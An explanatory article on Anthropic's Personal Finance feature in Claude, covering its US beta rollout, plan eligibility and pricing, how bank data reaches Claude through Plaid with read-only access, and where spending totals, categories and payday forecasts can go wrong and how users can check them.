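# Personal Finance in Claude: Anthropic's bank-account feature

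## What did Anthropic launch, and who can use it?

Personal Finance in Claude is a feature that answers questions about a person's money using records from their bank and card accounts. Anthropic, an American AI company, began rolling it out to paying subscribers in the United States on 5 November 2026. After linking an account, a subscriber can ask in ordinary words where the month's money went, which bills are coming up, or whether a charge looks wrong. Claude can read the accounts but cannot move money.

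Claude is Anthropic's AI assistant, a competitor of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text of its own, and people use it mostly by typing into a chat window on the web, on a computer or on a phone. It can also search the web, run code and write documents. Users who wanted help with a budget could already paste a bank statement into a chat and ask about it. With Personal Finance, they can instead link an account, which means authorising a service to receive data from it, and Claude then gets the balances and transactions from the bank.

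Anthropic calls the feature a beta, meaning that customers can use it while the company is still working on it and expects to change it. Claude connects to users' accounts through Plaid, a US data aggregator, which collects account data from many banks with the customer's permission and passes it to apps. Users grant read-only access, so Claude can see the account data but can't move money or change anything in the account.

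### The launch

Anthropic announced the feature on 5 November 2026 in *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), which gives that week as the start of the beta. The technology site Android Authority had already spotted the feature in development in September, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026). Much of the press has since called the product Claude Personal Finance.

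OpenAI began letting some US subscribers link their financial accounts to ChatGPT before Anthropic launched its feature, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) puts the gap at nearly six months.

Anthropic launched the feature while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company filed an amended S-1, the registration document that comes before a US stock-market listing. It plans to list on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT. Any link between the listing and the launch date is a guess, though a product that households open every day would be useful to show investors.

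Anthropic is rolling the feature out gradually. The day after the launch, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reported that the company had set no date for finishing the rollout or for taking the feature outside the United States. Someone who lives in the United States and pays for an eligible plan may therefore not have it yet. Subscribers who do have it see an entry labelled Personal Finance in Claude's sidebar, and Anthropic's instructions begin from there.

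On 23 November, eighteen days after the launch, *Anthropic adds personal finance feature to Claude* (Maxam, 2026) still described the feature as a US beta for the same three plans, with free users and subscribers abroad waiting for Anthropic to extend it.

### Who has it, and what it costs

Anthropic offers the feature on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans, which it sells to individuals. People on the Free plan do not get it, and neither do people on the Team and Enterprise plans, which organisations buy for their staff.

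Two of those names were less than a week old at the launch. Anthropic used to sell Max in two sizes, Max 5x and Max 20x. On 30 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that Max 5x was becoming Max and Max 20x was becoming Ultra, at unchanged prices. "Max 20x" in older articles therefore refers to today's Ultra.

The prices for individuals below exclude tax and come from Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* as it stood at the end of November. The prices for organisations come from *Claude · Anthropic*, a page on the price-tracking service ChangeRadar, which recorded them on 22 August. Anthropic may have changed them since.

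| Plan | Price per month | Personal Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No |
| Pro | $20, or $17 with a year paid up front | Yes, in the US |
| Max | $100 | Yes, in the US |
| Ultra | $200 | Yes, in the US |
| Team, Standard seat | $25, or $20 on annual billing (August) | No |
| Team, Premium seat | $125, or $100 on annual billing (August) | No |
| Enterprise | $20 a seat, plus charges for usage (August) | No |

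Pro is the cheapest plan that includes the feature, at $200 for a year paid in advance or $240 paid monthly. That is a fair amount to pay for only a spending tracker, though Pro also includes other features, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cost is hardly a concern for someone who already pays for Pro.

Personal Finance is available on Anthropic's paid personal plans, Pro, Max and Ultra, but not on the free plan or workplace subscriptions. Anthropic's announcement describes the same feature for all three plans, so paying more does not seem to buy a better version. Max and Ultra mainly raise the cap on how much a subscriber can use Claude. Max allows five times as much use as Pro, and Ultra allows ten times Pro's weekly amount. An employee whose company pays $125 a month for a Premium seat does not get Personal Finance, even though a Pro subscriber paying $20 does.

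Users can link only US banks, according to Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank*, which cites Anthropic's help pages. An American subscriber with a savings account in London or Toronto therefore can't link that account.

Era has a reason to emphasize this restriction, because it sells an alternative. The company offers a connector, an add-on that lets Claude use another company's service or data, and says it reaches banks in more than 40 countries. Anthropic allows connectors on every individual plan, including the free one, so some people outside the beta can still ask Claude about their bank accounts. But they would be using another company's product, under that company's terms, and Anthropic's assurances about Personal Finance would not automatically apply.

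### What a user finds on opening it

The sidebar entry leads to the hub, a separate area of Claude for conversations about money, with its own data rules. EconoTimes reports that the hub works in the web, desktop, iPhone and Android versions of Claude, and that a user can connect up to 16 banks. Anthropic suggests starting with one account and one question, such as "Can I afford a trip this spring?"

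In a longer example from the announcement, a user asks late in the month, ten days before payday, where their money went. Claude adds up the month's spending across all the connected accounts and sorts it by category. The total is $4,309.37, with more than half spent on rent and utilities and $1,024.51, a little under a quarter, spent on food and drink.

The user then asks whether that is more than usual, and Claude compares it with earlier months. When the user asks if there is anything else to notice, Claude points out a membership renewal. Finally, the user asks how much will be left before payday. Claude lists four payments due from the checking account before then and says $1,393.22 will remain.

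These figures come from a demonstration that Anthropic wrote to show the product at its best, so they illustrate the intended behaviour but are no evidence of how often Claude gets such sums right. Claude can find the month's total by adding up payments that have already happened, but to work out what will be left before payday, it has to predict which bills will recur, when, and for how much. As Anthropic describes it, the $1,393.22 is what remains after the four payments, so ten days of groceries and petrol would presumably still have to come out of it, and a user who took it for spare cash could end up short.

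Answering the question about the spring trip takes more than bank records. They can show how much a person usually has left at the end of a month, but not what the trip costs, what the person plans to do over the summer, or how anxious they get when the balance runs low. A sensible answer needs some of this information, which the user can supply in the conversation.

Claude can also look for things the user has missed. When asked whether anything seems off, it checks the linked accounts for duplicate charges, unexpected fees, and bills that have gradually risen over the year. Ehsan considers this the most useful part of the feature, particularly for people on fixed incomes, for whom a forgotten subscription or an unnoticed fee increase adds up over twelve months. This is plausible, but he doesn't give figures for how much money it saves.

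Claude also explains financial terms. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks what an APR (annual percentage rate, the yearly cost of borrowing) is and what it has cost them this year. Claude defines the term and adds up the interest the user has paid. It cannot look up the card's interest rate because it does not receive that information.

On request, Claude can present a user's finances visually, as a weekly spending chart, a calendar of upcoming bills, or a dashboard of the numbers they want to track. The user can then ask for changes. Era also mentions budgets among the available displays.

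Budgeting apps have long sorted spending into categories and charted it. Anthropic's selling point is conversation. Users don't have to find the right screen or know the right term, and they can ask follow-up questions. EconoTimes quotes Will Robinson, Plaid's chief technology officer, making the same case, that most people already have enough financial information but lack help making sense of it. Plaid earns money when apps connect to banks through it, so Robinson is not a neutral judge of the demand.

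### What Anthropic says it does not do

Anthropic says Personal Finance cannot move, manage or invest money and isn't designed to give investment advice. It has no advertising or sponsored recommendations, and it offers no credit cards, loans or savings accounts of Anthropic's own.

The assurance about moving money is firmer than some of the others because the user approves only read-only access. If Claude misreads a question about paying off a card, it still cannot make a transfer through Personal Finance. The worst immediate result is a wrong answer, though the user may act on it. Anthropic warns that Claude can make mistakes and advises users to ask which transactions lie behind a number and to check important figures with the bank.

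The sentence about investment advice is weaker. "Isn't designed to" describes a purpose, and a user can still ask which fund to buy. Claude is limited in practice because it can see the balance of an investment account but not the shares or funds in it. Ehsan explains that, for a reader close to retirement, Claude can show where the money in the checking account went but cannot review a retirement account or judge whether a mortgage rate is good. Anthropic's own sample questions, about affording a trip or how much one could save each month, do ask for advice in the everyday sense of a view on what to do with money.

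The promise about advertising and financial products matters because many budgeting apps, as Ehsan notes, earn a referral fee when a user signs up for a card or a loan. That fee gives them a reason to recommend those products. Anthropic charges for the subscription instead and earns no commission on Claude's answers about debt. But the promise is a commercial policy that Anthropic can change whenever it likes, whereas it would need the user's permission to turn read-only access into the ability to make payments.

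### What Anthropic plans next

Anthropic has said it is exploring work with licensed professionals and regulated financial firms. According to Maxam, the purpose is to help with more complex financial choices, which would bring Claude closer to the kinds of help that Personal Finance does not currently offer. Maxam also reports that Anthropic has invited banks, wealth managers and other institutions to help design later features. That claim deserves a little caution, because the article is labelled as researched with AI and checked by an editor. The plan to work with professionals and regulated firms is better supported, since EconoTimes reported it separately on 6 November, adding that Anthropic had given no timetable.

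## How do bank records reach Claude, and what can it see?

The record of a card purchase passes through at least three companies before Claude can count it: the bank that issued the card, Plaid, and Anthropic. Suppose a subscriber pays for dinner at a restaurant. The restaurant requests approval for $60, and the bank records a pending transaction. The subscriber then adds a $12 tip. A day or two later, the restaurant collects its payment, and the bank replaces the pending entry with a final one of $72. Claude may report $60, $72 or nothing, depending on when Plaid last checked with the bank and what the bank shares.

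Anthropic's announcement only outlines the sign-in through Plaid, the approval of read-only access and the data that Claude receives. The details below come mostly from Plaid's developer documentation, which describes how apps in general connect to banks. Much of it must apply to Claude too, but some depends on settings, which Anthropic may have chosen differently from the typical app.

### Linking the card

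Before Claude can receive anything about the dinner, the user has to link the card. Plaid runs this step in a window of its own, named Link, which opens inside the app. According to Plaid's *Link overview*, apps have no other way to connect a real account, so the steps in Claude should be close to these:

1. Anthropic's servers ask Plaid for a temporary key that opens the window. It normally lasts four hours.
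2. The user picks their bank from a list. Plaid also tells the user which types of data the app needs, a step that Plaid's *User experience* guide calls data transparency messaging.
3. The user signs in. At most of the largest banks this happens on the bank's own website or in its app.
4. The user chooses which accounts to share. Someone can share a checking account and leave out a credit card behind the same login.
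5. Plaid gives the app another temporary key, good for 30 minutes. Anthropic's servers exchange it for an access token and store that.

An access token is a revocable digital key that lets a service fetch specified data without holding the user's password. Plaid's *Glossary* explains that each token covers one login at one bank, so a single token can cover a checking account, savings account and credit card that share a login. The token has no expiry date, so the user doesn't have to sign in again for every question. It doesn't work alone, because Plaid also requires the app's ID and secret code with each request.

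People who have used Plaid before may go through a shorter process to connect their accounts. More than 100 million consumers have a Plaid Passport, the company's record of a person and the accounts they have connected. When they confirm their phone number, Plaid can offer them those accounts again. In its guidance for banks, Plaid reserves the full bank sign-in for accounts the customer has not shared before. Anthropic says it connects accounts only after users sign in to their bank themselves through Plaid. If Claude uses the shortcut, a returning user may have signed in months earlier, for a different app.

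### Who gets the password

Anthropic promises that Claude does not ask for or see the user's bank password, and this should hold at every bank. But data aggregators can access an account in two ways, and in one of them the password goes to a company other than the bank.

At most big US banks, Plaid uses the bank's own interface for sharing data. The sign-in follows OAuth, an industry standard that lets customers give an app access without giving it their password. The user leaves Plaid's window, signs in at the bank, approves the sharing and returns. According to Plaid's guide for banks, *Implementing the OAuth flow*, the bank checks the password and any second proof of identity, then issues a token to Plaid, which issues its own token to the app. Anthropic therefore gets access through a token from Plaid, and neither company has the password.

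In the older method, Plaid logs in as the customer. The user types their username and password into Plaid's window, along with a one-time code if the bank asks for one. Plaid needs to keep the login details because it has to log in again to collect later transactions. In *OAuth Connections*, Mastercard, which runs a rival aggregation service, gives this as a main reason to switch to tokens, since they remove the need to pass or store usernames and passwords. Plaid sees the password under the older method, but Claude still never does.

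Anthropic's promise about passwords is also not very distinctive, since any app that uses Plaid in the normal way can make it. *Bank account linking*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, describes the same arrangement as standard. Customers enter their login on a screen run by the bank or the linking provider, never on the servers of the business that wants the data.

The connection method depends on the bank. Most of the biggest banks use OAuth. Plaid says these include Wells Fargo, Citi, Chase, Capital One and Bank of America, along with American Express and the credit union Navy Federal. Smaller banks and credit unions are more likely to use the older method. According to Plaid's *OAuth guide*, customers of the same bank may have different kinds of connection while the bank is switching over. Users can usually tell which kind they have by where they enter their password. With OAuth,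 they enter it on the bank's own site or in its app and it stays with the bank, while the older method sends Plaid the password they type into its window.

Keverenge notes that Bank of America recently warned customers against sharing their banking passwords with AI assistants. Linking a Bank of America account does not go against that advice, because the customer signs in at the bank. Personal Finance does not require customers to type their password into a chat with Claude, which would go against the advice.

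### What keeps the access read-only

Reece (2026), a software developer, noted that the similar feature in ChatGPT was read-only and assumed that Plaid enforced this. That is a reasonable guess, though the bank can enforce part of the restriction itself.

Anthropic's announcement states the read-only limit but does not describe the mechanism behind it. Plaid's general practice fills in most of that.

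Plaid sells its data as separate products, and an app specifies which ones it wants when it opens the linking window. Transaction history is one product, while payment details come through others, called Auth and Transfer. When an app uses either of those, Chase, for example, supplies substitute account and routing numbers that work for ACH transfers, the ordinary electronic payments between US banks. Claude receives only the last four digits of an account number, which aren't enough to set up a transfer. This is consistent with the app not requesting Auth or Transfer, though Anthropic hasn't published the list of products it requests.

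At a bank that uses OAuth, the customer may be able to allow some kinds of information and refuse others. If an app requests something the customer hasn't allowed, Plaid returns an error instead of the data. To get more access later, the app has to send the customer back through the linking window to approve it. So Anthropic could not give Claude the power to pay bills just by changing the model or its instructions.

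These barriers are stronger at a bank with its own interface, because the bank can restrict what Plaid may collect. The older method uses the customer's password, which generally gives access to everything the customer can do online, including payments. Read-only access then depends on Plaid's systems and conduct, with no separate limit set by the bank, so the user is trusting Plaid with more. Claude is no more able to make a payment in that case, because Anthropic still holds only a Plaid token.

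### From the bank's records to an answer

Once the card is linked, Plaid can collect the record of the Friday dinner. It typically checks for new transactions one to four times a day, depending on the bank, and notifies the app when it finds any.

Bank transaction descriptions can be hard to read. A bank might describe a restaurant meal with a shortened business name, a terminal number and part of the city's name. Robinson (2026), in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, calls such descriptions fragmented, inconsistent and often cryptic, and says that Plaid runs them through a model trained on de-identified data from its network. The model identifies the merchant and the type of payment, so Plaid can pass on records in a common format whichever bank they came from. Robinson's company sells this service, but an app does need some such step to compare spending on cards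 from different banks. Anthropic's announcement does not specify which of Plaid's labels Claude receives with the transactions.

If the bank shares pending transactions and Plaid checks on Saturday morning, Claude can count the dinner as $60. Its total will be $12 short until the final entry appears and Plaid collects it. Capital One and several other banks don't provide pending transactions. If their customers ask on Saturday what they spent on eating out that week, the total could omit the dinner.

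Balances have the same problem. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's Help Center, they may be a day or two behind the bank's records. The delay hardly matters for a question about last month, but it matters a lot for somebody with $100 in a checking account who asks whether they can spend $80 today, because a $40 debit from yesterday may not have reached Claude yet. In Anthropic's demonstration, Claude forecasts to the cent how much money will be left before payday, but an out-of-date starting balance could make such a forecast wrong.

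Claude receives up to two years (730 days) of past transactions, the most that Plaid supplies. Plaid provides 90 days if an app doesn't specify a length. Two years is enough to compare this December with last December or to notice that an annual insurance premium has gone up, although the premium will appear only about twice. In the first few seconds after an account is linked, Claude may see no transactions, because Plaid can return an empty list if an app requests them that early. This doesn't mean that the link has failed.

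### What Claude receives and what it doesn't

The items listed as visible in this table come from Anthropic's announcement. EconoTimes and Ehsan report the items listed as missing, and EconoTimes attributes them to Anthropic's Help Center. The questions are examples.

| Data | Does Claude receive it? | A question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's name; account's name, type and last four digits | Yes | Which of my accounts have I linked? |
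| Balances | Yes | How much do I have in all my accounts together? |
| Credit limits | Yes | How close am I to the limit on this card? |
| Up to two years of transactions | Yes | Did I spend more on groceries this autumn than last? |
| Investment holdings | No | How much of my retirement account is in shares? |
| Trades | No | What did I pay for the fund I bought in March? |
| Interest rates | No | Is my mortgage rate higher than the rates on offer today? |
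| Loan terms | No | When will I make the last payment on my car? |

Plaid can supply much of what is missing. Its products include Investments and Liabilities, and Reece quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT can access both kinds of data for connected accounts. Anthropic's list looks more like what an app gets from the transactions product alone, which covers checking and savings accounts, credit cards and student loans, according to Plaid's *Introduction to Transactions*. Claude will therefore probably see little more than the balance of a linked brokerage account or mortgage. It is unclear why Anthropic limited the data this way. Leaving out holdings keeps Claude further from investment advice, and the company can expand the list later if users agree.

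A user can easily fill some of the gaps, for example by typing in the mortgage rate from a statement. Claude can also estimate a credit card's interest rate, because interest charges appear among the transactions. A charge of $40 in a month when the user owed about $2,000 is 2% a month, or roughly 24% a year. The estimate is rough because card companies usually calculate interest on a balance that changes every day. This method doesn't work for a typical mortgage payment, which appears as a single sum covering interest, loan repayment and often property tax and insurance.

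Other gaps are harder to notice because they depend on which accounts the user linked. If the subscriber had linked only a checking account, Claude would see one large monthly payment to the card company, but not the dinner or any other purchase behind it. Similarly, Claude can see a cash withdrawal but not what the cash bought. Its spending totals cover only the linked accounts, so for some households they will be well below what the household spends.

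### Limits and broken connections

Era and EconoTimes both report that a user can connect at most 16 US banks. This limit should affect very few people, since one bank login can cover several accounts. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 institutions, according to Robinson, so most Americans should find their bank among them.

Some accounts can't be linked even when the user finds their bank. Capital One does not let customers link credit cards whose payments are past due, even though people who have fallen behind might have more use than most for a clear list of what they owe and when it's due.

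Links can also break because the customer's permission at the bank often expires, even though the access token does not. Plaid lists American Express, Bank of America, Capital One, Charles Schwab, Citibank, Fidelity, Navy Federal, PNC and TD Bank as requiring renewal every 12 months. USAA allows 18 months, and Brex, which serves businesses, allows three months. Plaid alerts the app a week before the permission expires. If the user does not renew in time, the data stops until they go through the linking window again. Many people who linked a bank in November 2026 will first need to renew in November 2027.

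Changing a password can also break a link, particularly under the older method, because the password the aggregator stored no longer works. Banks can interrupt links too when they replace their systems. Bank of America is moving existing connections to a new interface during 2026, and customers on the old one have to approve the sharing again or lose the link. Anyone who linked the bank through Claude in November may have started on the new interface, but Plaid's guide doesn't make this clear.

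If a user links accounts at Chase, PNC or Schwab, then links again with the same login but selects a different set of accounts, the bank cancels the earlier connection. This could happen to someone who linked a Chase checking account and later wants to add a Chase card, unless the app sends them to update the existing link.

If a link breaks completely, it produces an error that the app can show to the user. But the app gets no alert when a customer uses the bank's website to withdraw permission for one account while leaving the others shared. Plaid then treats that account as if the customer had closed it, so new transactions stop and the account drops out of the data. Unless Anthropic has built its own check, a user who had forgotten about the change might ask why spending fell in October and be told they had been thrifty, when the real cause was a missing card. Users can guard against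 this by asking Claude which accounts a total includes.

Users can end the sharing by unlinking the bank in Claude. Ehsan adds that they can also withdraw access through Plaid's consumer site, and many banks offer the same control on their own sites. Withdrawal at the bank can take 24 to 48 hours to show up as a broken connection in Plaid's system. To limit or withdraw Plaid's access to an individual Chase account, a customer has to use the Security Center in Chase's online banking. Those permissions still apply if the customer deletes the link and makes a new one with the same login. Unlinking the bank in Claude stops Claude from seeing the account, but deleting the data Anthropic has already received is a separate step.

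## How does Claude turn transactions into an answer, and where do errors enter?

A bank lists payments one at a time, so to answer "Where did my money go this month?", Claude has to choose which accounts and dates to include, leave out transactions that aren't spending, sort the rest into categories, add them up, compare the total with earlier months and explain the result. A mistake in an early step carries through to the final figure.

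Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how Claude turns transactions into an answer. Claude might rely on Plaid's labels, write a short program to add the figures, or read the transactions as text. But any method has to follow the same steps, and the common mistakes are well known. Plaid tells developers what to expect from its data, and OpenAI, whose ChatGPT feature also uses Plaid, tells users why a spending breakdown may be wrong.

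When everything works, the answer should look like the one in Anthropic's launch example, which is an illustration and not a test. In that example, Claude reports $4,309.37 in spending, including more than half on rent and utilities and $1,024.51 on food and drink, with $1,393.22 left before payday after four payments.

### Choosing the accounts and dates

"This month" could reasonably mean the calendar month, the time since the last payday, or the period on a card statement, and these usually give different totals.

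Even with the period settled, whether a purchase falls within it can depend on which date is used. Plaid's *Transactions*, a reference for developers, distinguishes the day the bank authorised a payment from the day it posted, when the bank made the entry final. In one sample record, a Walmart purchase authorised on 22 September posted on 24 September. With the same gap, a purchase authorised on 30 September would post in October. Plaid recommends showing users the authorised date where the bank supplies it, because that is generally the day they made the purchase.

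Rent causes a bigger version of this problem. Suppose a tenant pays October's rent on 1 October, November's on Friday 30 October and December's on 1 December. October contains two rent payments and November none. Claude could add up both months correctly and still mislead a user who wanted to know whether their spending had fallen.

The total also depends on which accounts the user links. An unlinked card makes it too low, while a joint account can make it too high by including someone else's purchases. The records don't show who a purchase was for, so a user who wants only their own share has to tell Claude how the household splits its costs.

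### Removing what isn't spending

Here is an invented month for someone who has linked a checking account and a credit card.

| Account | Money out | Amount | Is it spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Rent | $1,800 | Yes |
| Checking | Payment to the credit card | $900 | No, the card purchases already count |
| Checking | Transfer to savings | $500 | No, the user still has the money |
| Card | Purchases | $900 | Yes |
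| Card | Pending copy of a $60 purchase that has already posted | $60 | No, it is the same purchase |

Adding every outflow gives $4,160. The person spent $2,700 (the rent plus the card purchases), so that total is too high by $1,460, or 54%.

The card payment is the largest part of the error, but ignoring all card payments wouldn't always fix it. A card payment should count as spending only if the user hasn't linked the card. If the user had linked only the checking account, the $900 payment would be the only record of the card purchases, and removing it would bring spending down to $1,800, which is $900 too low. Even then, the payment only roughly matches the month's card purchases, because a November payment often covers purchases from October.

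Transfers are easier to spot when the user has linked both accounts. Plaid records money leaving an account as a positive amount and money arriving as negative, so the savings transfer appears as 500 in checking and −500 in savings. A program can look for equal and opposite amounts a day or two apart and drop both. If the user hasn't linked the savings account, the program has only a record of $500 leaving checking, which could just as well be a payment to a builder.

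The $60 duplicate comes from the way banks handle card purchases. According to Plaid's *Transaction states*, a pending transaction usually takes one to five business days to post, and rarely up to fourteen. Plaid treats the posted version as a new transaction and tells the app to add it and remove the pending one. The two instructions can arrive on different pages of the same update, and an app that adds the new entry without removing the old one will count the purchase twice. Mastercard's *Understanding Transaction Data* also gives no guarantee of continuity between a pending transaction and the final one, so the problem isn't limited to Plaid.

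Some pending charges never become purchases. Hotels, petrol stations and car-rental firms often place a temporary hold on a card, and the hold then disappears. An app could avoid both problems by ignoring pending charges, but its totals would then miss the last few days of real spending.

*Finances in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for its rival feature, warns that a breakdown may be wrong if it counts transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements or duplicate pending transactions as spending. OpenAI doesn't say how often these errors happen, and Claude may handle such transactions better or worse. But both services get their data through Plaid, so Claude probably has to deal with the same problems at least sometimes.

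Reimbursements are hard to handle because the bank's records may not link them to the original purchase. Say a user pays $160 for dinner for four, and three friends each send back $40. The user's own dinner cost $40, so if Claude treats the friends' payments as income, it overstates food spending by $120. It would still answer "Am I spending more than I make?" correctly, because it overstates income by the same amount.

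### Sorting the rest into categories

Categorisation means assigning each transaction to a type of spending, such as rent or food. Plaid can supply a broad category, a more detailed one and a confidence level. In one of Plaid's samples, the bank describes a purchase as "Dd Doordash Burgerkin". Plaid identifies Burger King as the merchant and DoorDash as the marketplace, then categorises the purchase as fast food within food and drink.

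"Very high" confidence means that Plaid is, by its own estimate, more than 98% sure of the category, and "high" means more than 90%. At the bottom of the "high" band, up to one in ten labels could be wrong.

Plaid says it typically fills in the category for 95% of transactions, so a household with 100 transactions a month should expect about five without one. Plaid fills in the merchant's name for 97% of transactions that have a merchant. These percentages don't measure how often the category or name is correct.

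A purchase that mixes categories can cause errors even when Plaid recognises the shop. Suppose a user spends $150 at a superstore, $90 of it on food and $60 on clothes. The bank has the total but not the receipt. Plaid aims to give each transaction one correct category, according to its *Introducing a new categorization taxonomy and category list*, so it doesn't split the $150. Plaid's sample Walmart purchase is labelled general merchandise, with the highest confidence level. If Claude follows Plaid's label, someone who buys all their groceries at Walmart could see a food total far below what they spend on food. Claude could guess that some of the money went on groceries, but it couldn't find out how much.

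Payments to people are even harder to interpret. A $600 transfer to somebody named Alex might be a share of the rent, a loan or payment for concert tickets. Cheques and account transfers often have no merchant name. The user can tell Claude what the $600 was for.

PYMNTS's *Plaid Launches Predictive Transaction Categories to Support AI for Banks* describes a newer Plaid model that uses AI-assisted labels and targeted human review. It adds more than a dozen subcategories for income, repayments, disbursements, bank fees and transfers. The new repayment and transfer labels should also help an app avoid double-counting, since they make it easier to see which payments to leave out.

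A wrong category does less damage than a wrongly included transfer. If Claude files the whole $150 under shopping, the month's total is still right and only the split between categories is wrong, though that split matters to someone trying to stick to a food budget.

### Adding up, comparing and explaining

Adding is the easiest step for an ordinary computer program. A language model that writes out a long sum as text can drop an item or get a digit wrong, and only tests can show how often it does. Claude can run code, which would avoid most such errors, but Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether Claude does so for these totals.

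Comparison needs more judgement. In Anthropic's example, the user asks late in the month whether their spending is more than usual. Suppose the date is the 21st. Comparing the $4,309.37 spent so far with the first 21 days of each earlier month is fairer than using complete months or scaling the total up to 30 days. Using complete months would make the user's current spending look low, because nine or ten days of spending are still to come. Scaling up gives about $6,156, which is probably much too high because rent isn't due again before the month ends.

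"Usual" is also ambiguous. If someone spent $2,600, $2,700 and $3,900 in the last three months, and the $3,900 month included a holiday, the average is about $3,067. Spending $2,900 this month is below that average but more than the person spends in an ordinary month, so Claude could truthfully call it either lower or higher than usual.

A change in labels can also look like a change in spending habits. Plaid lets apps that already use it switch to its newer categories when they choose. If an app switched in June without relabelling earlier transactions, some purchases could fall under a different category from that month on, even if the user kept buying the same things.

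Claude can easily go beyond the evidence in its explanation. For example, it might say the user was too busy to cook when the transactions show only that the user made six more restaurant payments than in October.

### Working out what is left before payday

The basic calculation is short:

**money left = balance now − payments due before payday**

The formula leaves out everyday spending, so in Anthropic's example that spending still has to come out of the $1,393.22. If the date is again the 21st, the user has been spending about $49 a day on food and drink. Ten more days at that rate would cost $488 and leave about $905. Food bought on a credit card wouldn't reduce the checking balance before payday but would add to the next card bill.

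In another invented case, a user has $2,000 in checking. Before payday they owe $80 for the phone, $120 for electricity, $350 on a car loan and $450 on a credit card, which comes to $1,000. Claude forecasts that $1,000 will be left. Each row below changes one detail of this case.

| What the forecast misses | Error | Money really left |
|---|---|---|
| The user hasn't linked the card. The forecast assumes last month's payment of $450, but this month's bill is $700. | $250 | $750 |
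| A car-insurance premium of $400, due every six months, is payable next week. | $400 | $600 |
| A $150 debit left the account yesterday, and the balance doesn't include it yet. | $150 | $850 |

If all three happened together, the user would have $200 instead of $1,000.

The delayed balance is probably the most common of the three. Plaid often supplies a stored balance, which is at least as recent as its last update of the account's transactions. Apps that need a live figure can make a separate request. EconoTimes reported a lag of a day or two, which suggests that Claude usually uses the stored balance. Such delays are normal in this sort of app. NerdWallet's app, for instance, updates linked balances about once every 24 hours, according to the company's *Refresh Bank Account Information*.

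A forecast can also be too low. Many banks report both a current balance and an available balance, and the available balance usually already excludes pending payments. If Claude starts from the available balance and subtracts the pending $120 electricity payment again as an upcoming bill, the forecast will be $120 too low. That mistake might make someone put off a purchase they could afford, while a forecast that is too high can lead to an overdraft.

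### Finding bills, double charges and price rises

The payday forecast depends on knowing which bills will recur. These are usually found by looking for payments to the same company at regular intervals. Plaid sells an add-on that does this, and its documentation shows what the rules can look like. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether Claude uses the add-on.

Plaid's add-on groups similar payments into a stream. It treats a stream as established after three payments at a steady interval, or two if the bill is annual. It then gives the average amount, the latest amount and, where possible, the date of the next payment. Plaid recommends at least 180 days of history, and Claude has two years.

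The choice of amount affects the forecast. A sample electricity bill averages $85, but the latest payment was $100, so a forecast based on the average would be $15 too low if the next bill matched the last one. Irregular bills are harder to forecast. Plaid's named intervals are weekly, every two weeks, twice a month, monthly and annual, so an insurance premium due every six months would presumably be labeled "unknown".

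A detector like this can wrongly flag a habit as a weekly bill, such as a $14 lunch bought at the same café three Fridays in a row. It can also miss a free trial that will become a paid subscription next Tuesday, because the records don't contain any payments for it yet.

An app can look for double charges by searching for two payments of the same amount to the same merchant within a few days. Two $3 train fares on one day would match even though the passenger made both journeys. The search would miss a restaurant that ran a card twice, once for $60 and once for $72 with the tip, because the amounts differ. Allowing for small differences would catch the restaurant's double charge, but it would also flag many more pairs of ordinary purchases.

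A price rise shows up as a larger amount in a series of payments. Comparing payments works best for fixed-price subscriptions, where a move from $16 to $18 has few other explanations. An electricity bill that climbs in August could be a false alarm, since the household may have run the air conditioning more. If the price per unit goes up 10% while the household uses 10% less, a $100 bill becomes $99, and anyone looking only at the payments would miss the price rise.

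When Claude flags a charge, the user can look it up in a minute or two. When Claude says that nothing looks off, the user has no specific charge to look up, so that answer shouldn't replace reading the statement.

### Checking an answer

Users can start by asking which transactions lie behind a number, as Anthropic advises. It also helps to ask for the date, account and amount of each one, and for a list of what Claude left out. In the $2,700 example, the list of omissions should contain the $900 card payment, the $500 transfer and the $60 duplicate. If any of these is missing, Claude has probably counted it as spending. Adding up the included transactions is also useful, because Claude wrote both the list and the total, and they may not match.

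Checking one category by hand takes longer but doesn't rely on Claude's account of its work. The user picks a category, finds the payments in the bank's app that belong in that category, and adds them up. Groceries or restaurants make a better test than rent, which is a single payment and leaves little room for error. If the result differs from Claude's total, the missing or extra payment often points to the cause, such as a superstore that Claude filed under shopping. A match in groceries doesn't prove much about transfers, so those are worth checking separately.

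The most thorough check is against the bank statement. Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, a guide to a different Claude product, describes reconciling as matching the bank's records with one's own books, transaction by transaction. A user can do the same with Personal Finance by asking for only the posted transactions from the exact dates the statement covers. Otherwise the two lists will differ even when neither contains an error.

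There is a quick version for a credit card:

**amount owed at the end = amount owed at the start + purchases, interest and fees − payments and refunds**

Suppose the card in the invented month started with $900 owed. Adding $900 of purchases and subtracting the $900 payment leaves $900 owed, which should match the statement. If Claude's list includes the duplicate $60 purchase, the total is $960 and won't match. This check won't reveal a wrong category, since moving a purchase from food to clothing leaves the balance the same. To check a payday forecast, the user can compare it with today's balance in the bank's app and the bills they know are coming.

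Users may have to repeat their corrections. Era, which sells a competing connector, cites Anthropic as saying that Claude is designed to keep any chat that has used linked accounts out of its memory and past-chat searches. OpenAI says ChatGPT can remember relevant corrections for future finance conversations. A Claude user who has to explain every month that the $600 to Alex is rent could keep a note of such facts and paste it in before asking about spending.

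## Do such tools give sound answers and improve people's finances?

A user can check one total against a bank statement, but measuring how often Claude gets such totals right across users requires checking its answers to many questions. Neither Anthropic nor any journalist or outside researcher appears to have published such a test of Personal Finance in Claude in the month since its launch. Press coverage has mostly described the feature. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compares the two products' features and privacy settings.

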